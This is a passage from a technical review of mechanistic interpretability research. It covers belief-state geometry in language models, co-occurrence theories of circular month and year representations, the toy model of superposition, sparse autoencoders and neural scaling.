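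Shuffled labels address only part of this problem. They show that the activations contain information about the input, but a belief is itself a function of the input, so a layer that stored the last few tokens might approximate the belief well without performing any belief update. Comparing the network with untrained networks and simpler predictors, and measuring the effects of changing its activations, is more informative.

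### Tests on pretrained language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. They used 40 of these sources, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to occur in the training text. The language models had to infer each source's rules from the prompt. Late in the prompt, linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

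Some of that accuracy has little to do with the full beliefs, since probes also did surprisingly well on letters from simplified sources in which each letter depended on at most the one before. The true source still gave a better fit for most settings. In two of the four families of sources, the activations also contained belief information that next-token predictions could not account for. In Mess3, a linear probe cannot distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions.

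Balcells and colleagues then replaced the beliefs encoded at the last ten positions. Doing this in the later layers moved the output towards the prediction for the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. They acknowledge that the next-token part of the belief could explain this effect.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that beliefs were linearly readable in a pretrained model, where they formed a noisy version of the fractal. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe read the beliefs well, but replacing the entire residual vector at a position failed to steer the output. They concluded that language models approximate the ideal prediction from a limited window of recent tokens instead of updating a belief step by step.

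This conclusion rests partly on interventions in another model, Qwen-3-1.7B. Changing a representation based on recent tokens affected that model's output more than changing either of two alternatives. The representation consisted of predicted scores for the next token, so it may have had an advantage because it was close to the output. Changing the ideal belief also steered the output.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart when old tokens soon stop mattering. The additive formula is a weighted sum over past tokens, and in Mess3 with x = 0.15, a token eight steps back has under 1% of the latest token's weight, so a short window gives almost the full belief. Dai and colleagues also tested a source whose hidden state changes slowly, where the accounts should differ more, and the recent-token representation still had the stronger effect.

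Artificial prompts cannot show whether a language model represents such beliefs when it reads ordinary text. Natural text has no known generator, so nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for it. In 2024, Shai and colleagues expected those beliefs to need more dimensions than a residual stream has, and left open how a network would compress them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that base language models use curved surfaces to encode estimates about sequences of numbers, but did not extend the result to ordinary language.

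Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known variable in ordinary-looking text. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching at random between neighbouring directions. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text that used the same eight directions but jumped between them in any order, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from detecting the current direction, and at most a small part from learning the ring's order. The transformer's average activations for the eight directions did form a ring in the correct order, but it explained only 38% of their variation.

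In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in the pretrained model Gemma-2-9B as it processed web text, and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also responded clearly to interventions. It seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, but another language model, used as a judge, could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary because there were no true beliefs to compare them with.

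## Do word statistics fix the shape of concepts in language models?

Theorists can't calculate an ideal predictor's beliefs for natural text, but they can count how often words occur near one another. For some families of words, such as the months, they have derived a geometric shape from those counts alone. The derivation works well for word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word one fixed vector. Language models often contain similar shapes, but the proofs don't cover these models, and experimenters had seen most of the shapes before theorists derived them.

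### Circles, curves and maps

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and found that the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The years of the twentieth century also formed a circle in GPT-2.

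In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and events, and used linear probes to read approximate coordinates and dates from the residual stream. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026, first online in 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Other researchers call these bends ripples.

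### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a word-embedding method from 2013, adjusts its vectors so that words that often occur together have large inner products and randomly paired words have small ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a slightly simplified version learns. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur within the same short stretch of text. The important table is

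Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times that often, and −2 if they never appear together.

Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial that approximates it when the vectors are small, and chose a convenient weighting of word pairs. Up to constants, the loss then becomes

‖WWᵀ − M‖²

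where row i of W is the vector for word i. The vectors are much shorter than the vocabulary, with 200 numbers each for 10,000 words in one experiment, so WWᵀ can only approximate M. The best approximation uses the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector here is a pattern φ across the words that multiplication by M only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. Along each principal component, word i sits at √λ · φ(i).

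This part of the theory does describe how the network changes during training. Under gradient flow from very small weights, the components grow one at a time, largest eigenvalues first, like the modes of a linear network. For random starting weights, the derivation drops some small terms without a complete proof that they stay small.

The simplifications made little difference on Wikipedia text. The simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec, and the two models had similar leading components. Vectors built from a more traditional table, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), completed only 8.4% of the analogies.

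### Why a ring produces sine waves

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) added the assumption that, within certain families of words, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j. They call this translation symmetry. January and February should then have the same entry as June and July.

Suppose L words lie on a ring and Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), where C is the same in both directions. Multiplying M by a cosine wave with n cycles around the ring gives

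Σᵢ C(i − j) cos(2πni/L) = λₙ cos(2πnj/L)

λₙ = Σₐ C(a) cos(2πna/L)

This follows from writing i as j + a and expanding the cosine of the sum. The terms containing sin(2πna/L) cancel, because each step a in one direction has a matching step in the other. The sine wave with n cycles is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. The first pair places the words on a circle of radius √(2λ₁/L). Saxe and colleagues derived a similar ring for linear networks, but here the table comes from real text. The next pair completes two cycles, and in three dimensions it bends the circle into a saddle shape that researchers had already seen in language models.

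The sizes of the waves depend on how quickly C falls with distance. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that the counts fit an exponential, C = e^(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the distance on a scale that gives the whole ring length 2. For the ring, they add up the contributions of repeated trips, since a mention of April near January could refer to the next April or the one after. With many words on the ring, the variance along each component of harmonic n is proportional to

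aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)

If σ = 1, this is 0.184 for the first harmonic and 0.049 for the second, so the first carries about 3.7 times the variance of the second and about 8.3 times that of the third. For a ring of only 12 words, the exact formula gives a ratio of 3.5 between the first two. In the limit of many words, that ratio lies between 1 and 4 for any σ, so the basic circle always carries the most variance.

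Historical years lie on a line with two ends. For an exponential C, the eigenvectors satisfy φ″ = −k²φ, whose solutions are again sine and cosine waves, but the ends allow only certain values of k. For the sine waves, k must satisfy tan k = −σk. If σ = 1, the first wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the earliest and latest years, and the second about 1.05. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples.

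Places are harder to analyze because they are unevenly spaced and their eigenvectors have no formula. Karkada and colleagues instead assumed that the matrix entry for two US states falls exponentially with the distance between them, chose the constants by eye and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map.

### Two new predictions

Karkada and colleagues set out to explain the circles, ripples and readable coordinates, which had already been observed, so these don't count as predictions of their theory. The researchers present two further consequences of the theory as new.

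The first prediction is that plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each follow a sine wave. In Wikipedia embeddings of the words for the years 1700 to 2020, the curves followed the formula, with σ fitted to the word counts. Small kinks appeared at the two world wars because Wikipedia's heavy coverage of those years breaks the symmetry. When the researchers treated each calendar date, such as January 1, as a single word, the 365 dates also traced Lissajous curves.

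The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, but usually not their absolute sizes. The simple version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive.

The second prediction is about how accurately a linear probe can recover a date or location from the first r components. For a sequence, the probe approximates a straight line with a sum of waves. The wave with n cycles has a coefficient proportional to 1/n, so omitting the higher waves leaves a squared error proportional to the sum of 1/n² over the omitted values of n, which is roughly 1/r. For a two-dimensional map, the error falls more slowly, as 1/√r. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many components for a sequence and four times as many for a map.

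Karkada and colleagues tested this on the embeddings for years from the twentieth century onward, fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the others. As the number of components increased, the error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate until, at 60 components, the probe could fit all 60 years exactly. The error on the other years peaked at the same number of components. This peak is familiar in regression, and a standard penalty on large coefficients removed it. The theorem gives only an upper bound, and it covers closed rings, not lines with ends.

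Both predictions are specific, and the paper describes them as novel. But it obtains its word vectors by decomposing M directly, not by running word2vec. The agreement therefore shows that the counts have the assumed symmetry, and only the 2025 comparison with word2vec connects this to training. The paper tests both predictions only in Wikipedia embeddings.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, a second group (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis of months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. A table that depended only on the interval between months explained 87% of the variation in the real table. The first four components matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the group shuffled the month labels. They too computed the vectors from the table.

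### Removing the months from one another's company

Karkada and colleagues then removed the statistics that the circle seemed to depend on, by setting each table entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but deleting those sentences would have set the entries to −2. They computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the original entries. The researchers left May out when finding the components because the word is also a verb.

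The information had survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the opposite, so neighbouring months have similar relations to the rest of the vocabulary. In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, the time of year t changes the probability of each word:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the word's own season, and g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If two words are independent once t is known, averaging over the year gives

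Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the gap between the two seasons. Translation symmetry, an assumption in the earlier derivation, now follows from a shared cause.

The model also explains why the edit had so little effect. With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, but the edit changes only the 144 entries in the month-by-month block, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change when N is large. The limited number of dimensions also matters. In the idealised theory, vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words would reproduce the zeros, and the months would no longer form a circle.

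The circle reappeared when the table contained only the edited months and ten strongly seasonal words. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it, as expected if number words have no season. This control strengthens the explanation, although the model accounts for a result that the researchers call surprising and did not predict.

### How far the theory reaches into transformers

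Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights, using short prompts that ended in a month, year or state. The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the leading patterns across 48 states varied gradually over the map. They tested EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors, only on the states, and it showed similar patterns.

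The researchers judged these matches mainly by eye, and tokenization complicated the comparison for the language model. Gemma reads digits separately, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations. The researchers also left out the strongest pattern among the states, which separated one-token names from two-token names. Low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the geography more faithfully.

A theory of word pairs may apply to transformers even though they can use far more than pairs. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, and later learning may build on the geometry that the simple correlations produce. Their seasonal model also suggests that if the time of year affects many words, representing it would help a network predict text, whatever statistics the network learns from. They also point to similar geometry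 in transformers that memorise graphs and in autoencoders trained on correlated features.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the unconstrained features model, which treats activations as freely adjustable, to next-token prediction. It derives concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics. None of these arguments proves that a trained transformer must have the predicted geometry. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying their theorems to activations "rests on an empirical premise".

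Their work on stars nevertheless gives the best evidence from large models. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues generalised the theory from rings to other symmetries. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly across the sphere reproduce its shape. Five that vary faster should come next, followed by seven that vary faster still.

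This ordering appeared in five of the seven models whose activations were available. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the best match to the slowest harmonics had an average cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled objects. For the next set of harmonics, the average was 0.73, against 0.17. The faster harmonics were a specific consequence that the original discoverers had not reported. The test also used pretrained language models. But the activations were already public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the derivation came first.

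The link to word counts is also weaker for stars than for months. In the Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with position in the sky (0.01). To obtain a sphere from text, Storan and colleagues had to select four star guides, from a set of 24 astronomy books, whose counts tracked position. Even then, the average cosine was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. In simulations, a sample 32 to 64 times larger would have matched the language model, so the difference could be due to the amount of text.

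*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the original probing result for places on Earth can be reproduced from word statistics. Probes on Llama-2 had explained 88 to 91% of the variance in coordinates. Averaging the fixed vectors of the words in each place's name explained 50 to 59%. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, explained 79% for the places they covered. For those same places, Llama-2-7B explained about 90%, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

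These scores are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Guessing each place's position as the average for its country would explain about 96% of the variance. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent while fitting the probes, every representation gave worse predictions for that continent than a constant guess. The slow waves of the theory would produce high scores, but so would associations that only identify countries.

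Related theories cover other shapes. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived the parallelograms behind analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" from attributes that a word either has or lacks. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to categories and subcategories, and finds the predicted pattern in the vectors that Gemma uses to score output tokens. A model built only from co-occurrence also reproduces a geometric relation between parent and child concepts that researchers had reported in language models, so the relation is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

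### Context and use

A word embedding gives "May" one vector for both the month and the verb, which pulls it off the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues found that this distortion lasted through all of Gemma's layers when the prompt was the bare word, but faded through the layers when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) finds that the geometry of colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions also changes from layer to layer. The co-occurrence theory gives each word a single position, so it cannot predict such changes.

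The theory also does not determine how a model uses a circular representation. After intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues concluded that these models use them for calendar arithmetic. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, for example, it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. The model represents the input month on a circle and returns the answer to circular form in late layers, but it does the addition in between in base ten.

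It is also unclear whether the points between words on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early or late time of day shifts a weekday towards its neighbour, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that clock times moved a weekday in Llama-3.1-8B by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

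Moving the activation steadily around the circle of days of the week at an early layer changed the model's output little near each day and quickly between days. The researchers concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which derives positions for the seven words and assigns no meaning to the points between them.

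## Did the toy model of superposition foresee what language models contain?

The toy model correctly predicted that researchers could extract large numbers of interpretable directions from a language model, but it was mostly wrong about how those directions are arranged. The co-occurrence theory describes one family of words at a time, whereas a language model has to fit all its features into the same few thousand dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network could do this through superposition, which means using overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

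### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

Their toy network receives n numbers, each the strength of an invented feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer, and b holds one adjustable constant per output. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

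Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the second sum over i ≠ j

Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from Saxe's work on linear networks. The first sum reflects the benefit of representing features, since it falls to zero as their directions reach length 1. The second is interference, the error that arises when feature directions overlap. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest.

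The ReLU changes this when features are rare. Most inputs that contain anything then contain a single active feature, and if that feature i has strength 1, the interference becomes

Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a slightly negative b removes small positive ones too.

The smallest example has two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this case for features that are either on, with probability p, or off. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both fails only when both are on, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The ReLU is essential because no linear readout of h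 can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of a few such arrangements by hand. The calculation implied that, as sparsity and importance vary, a network switches sharply between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. Trained networks showed similar boundaries. The method compares possible end points of training without following the path to them, and it can miss an end point that nobody thought of. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias b, and found another solution in which both features point the same way.

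### The pentagon

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best trained networks arranged the features as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If all directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the outputs before the ReLU are

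1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU sets both −0.81s to zero. The two remaining errors of 0.31 give a total squared error of 0.19.

The network could instead store four features as two opposite pairs and drop the fifth. It would then reproduce four of the five possible inputs perfectly and have an error of 1 on the other, for an average error of 0.20. The pentagon's small lead over this arrangement grows when the network adjusts b and the lengths. With a squared length of 1.45 and b = −0.45, the pentagon restores a feature of strength 1 exactly, but a feature of strength 0.5 comes out at only 0.28. Trained networks end up with a slightly negative b as a compromise. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the two pairs became better than the pentagon.

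The pentagon fails badly when two features that are not neighbours appear together. The directions of the first and third features, for example, add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points towards the second. The network therefore outputs 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent, and 0.19 for each of the two that are present. When each feature is active in 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs have one active feature and only 2% have more than one, so this failure is rare.

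Larger networks formed similar shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. In a pentagon this is 1/2.5, or 2/5. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at values such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, a puzzle from physics about spreading mutually repelling charges over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues noticed the resemblance after seeing the shapes, so it is an after-the-fact explanation. They thought the geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy network. Gradient descent also often stopped at worse arrangements, and for the pentagon experiments they trained each network several times and kept the best.

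### What to expect in a language model

Elhage and colleagues were more confident that superposition itself would generalise than that its geometry would. Their work suggested several things about language models:

- They represent more features than they have dimensions, in directions nearly at right angles.
- The rarer the features, the more of them share dimensions, so more neurons respond to several unrelated things.
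- Sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few, can recover the features.
- Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token, have less superposition.

Researchers already knew that some neurons respond to unrelated things, and the toy model was meant to explain why. The dictionary method also had a precedent. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had shown that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and that sparse coding can recover those vectors. Nobody had yet shown that the method would work inside a large language model.

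### Sparse autoencoders at scale

The sparse autoencoders that revealed the circles of days and months are a form of sparse dictionary learning. For an activation h of the language model, the autoencoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + a constant vector

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than h has dimensions. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, so most fᵢ are zero on any input. The formula for fᵢ has the same form as the toy network's readout, and a negative cᵢ can filter out interference in the same way.

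*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code or to sarcasm. Increasing a direction's activity changed the model's output in ways that fitted the direction's apparent meaning.

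In the largest dictionary, 65% of the directions were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it reflected the model's computations.

Researchers have since judged the method more harshly. Barez and colleagues list several recognised problems, including duplicate features, dictionaries that change with the random starting weights, splitting, where one feature becomes several, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values and found that it scored almost as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations. Cui and colleagues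 (2025) derived the best possible autoencoder for some simple settings where the true features are known, and it recovered those features only if they were extremely sparse. The dictionaries are still useful for particular tasks, such as monitoring a concept or steering a model's output.

Even a flawless sparse autoencoder would be only indirect evidence for the toy model. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so finding millions of directions does not measure how many features the model has. In Worrall's terms, the number is a free part of the theory. Finding an interpretable direction also does little to explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. If two features at right angles are each turned 45° from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments in which neurons came to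 represent several features by chance, because of their starting weights, in layers wide enough to give each feature its own dimension.

### Overlap and the width of the model

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived a quantitative consequence. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, counted over all ordered pairs, add up to at least

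d(d − m)/m

The pentagon meets this minimum exactly, at 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The average per pair is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when there are far more features than dimensions. In the toy network, an active feature j adds an error of about Wᵢ·Wⱼ to the output for feature i, so the loss should also fall roughly as 1/m, halving when the width doubles.

Without superposition, a network's loss comes from the features it drops, so the loss depends on how common those features are. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with the network's width m as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control the amount of superposition in toy networks, and they saw this pattern when superposition was weak. When it was strong, the loss followed 1/m for many frequency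 distributions and fell faster when the frequencies were very unequal.

"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" tested this on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. It treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the token's vector in the output layer as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Fitting the models' losses to a constant plus C/m^a gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied a = 0.88 ± 0.06.

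The overlap result is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions chosen at random also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. It shows that the token vectors are spread fairly evenly, but not that training arranged them to reduce overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable when tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions. The prediction for the loss exponent could more easily have failed. But wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues do not know how much of the improvement comes from depth. They also cite an earlier toy model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, but does so because noise averages out across redundant parts. Shi and colleagues add that nobody measured the layers before the output in this test.

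If the explanation is right, Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition, such as keeping vectors at equal length, could let small models match larger ones. They also expect depth to matter more than width in models with more than about 70 billion weights.

### When interference helps

The standard toy network has independent features, whereas real features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues ran small experiments with correlated features. The network put features that always appeared together at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and merged them if it had less still. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, examined correlations taken from real text and found that a network can use interference between features as well as suppress it.

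Suppose two features are always on or off together, and the hidden layer has one dimension. If both features have weight 1/√2, each output receives 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, and the reconstruction is perfect. More generally, if the data vary in only m dimensions, the best linear network has WᵀWx = x, up to a constant shift. The interference on feature i is then exactly (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of the signal that its own weight leaves out. Weight decay should favour this solution because its squared weights add up to m, whereas filtering out interference requires each of the n features to have a weight vector of length about 1, for a total of about n.

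In a setup called BOWS ("bag-of-words superposition"), each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, and the toy network has to restore the list. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. "December" helped the network restore "Christmas", and the months formed a circle like the one predicted from word statistics. The network restored "Beatles" and the band members' surnames poorly when they appeared alone but fairly well in context. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

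The older account still covers most words in this experiment. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues have no full theory of when each mechanism dominates. BOWS is also a toy network, so its link to language models is only a resemblance. Researchers have found circles and clusters of related features in language models, and Prieto and colleagues contrast these structures with the regular polytopes of the original work.

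### Features with more than one direction

The toy model assigns each feature a single direction and a strength. The circles for days and months and the curve for character counts don't fit that description, at least if each whole circle or curve counts as one feature. A dictionary of single directions can cover a curve only in pieces, which would inflate the number of features.

Some of these shapes may be combinations of ordinary linear features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Every pair of cities appeared together equally often, so correlations could not have shaped the result, yet linear probes recovered a map of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Latitude and longitude are two features with one direction each, and together they make a map without any superposition. When the researchers kept only those two directions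 of the embedding, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Nobody knows what share of a language model's features have this form, or how many can't be usefully described as separate directions.

### Computing with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues also argued that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the inputs were very sparse, every neuron served several features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that when the hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation, in which a bottleneck forces the network to compute with few neurons.

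A later toy network shows how easily a low loss can mislead. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues recount how Bhagat and colleagues then examined the setup. The features entered through fixed random directions that were not quite at right angles, so a little of each feature leaked into the others. The task was therefore equivalent to learning

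y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M holds the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had already learned the original task. The network had apparently gained its advantage by fitting the leaks. Their evidence comes from single training runs, and they did not work out the full mechanism.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on the clean version of the task. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. The choice of loss matters because higher powers give more weight to large errors. Under squared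 error, dropping 50 features at an error of 1 each gives the same total loss as an error of 0.71 on all 100. Under the fourth power, the equivalent error rises to 0.84, so a network that shares neurons among all the features can be less accurate on each and still have a lower loss than one that drops half of them.

Neural networks can compute in superposition. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) constructed a network that computes k logical ANDs without error using on the order of √k · log k neurons. The trained examples show that gradient descent can produce superposition in a toy network, but only for some losses and tasks.

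### Which expectations have held up?

Language models certainly represent more features than they have dimensions in the output layer, where the features are tokens and anyone can count both. The same is likely true of the intermediate layers, given how many distinct things a model can respond to, but no experiment has counted those features without relying on a dictionary whose size the researchers chose. The prediction about dictionary learning was loosely correct, since the method did find interpretable directions in a large model, but it is unsettled whether those directions are the model's own features. The test came after the prediction, although the same company was responsible for both.

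The prediction about mixture-of-experts models has hardly been tested, since Shi and colleagues could not find an experiment that checks it directly. Elhage and colleagues also suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In their toy network, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Later experiments on small classifiers support the mechanism, and in one, successful attacks fell to zero once the hidden layer had a dimension for every class. The evidence from larger networks conflicts. One group found signs of less superposition in more robust image networks, while another found that the estimated number of features can rise with robustness.

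The toy model was wrong, or at best too narrow, about how language models arrange features. Its regular polytopes depend on features being independent and equally common, and features in text are neither. Treating interference purely as noise also fails when words are correlated. The toy network's hidden layer has no preferred axes, whereas the residual stream of a trained transformer does.

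## Can the growth of attention patterns be worked out from the gradient?

Theorists have derived the growth of attention patterns from the gradient for small transformers on synthetic tasks, usually after fixing or simplifying some of the weights. Most of this work concerns the induction head, a circuit researchers had already found by inspection, so any new results are about when and how fast its parts form. A similar analysis of attention to the first token implied a previously unreported detail, which the same researchers then found in a pretrained language model.

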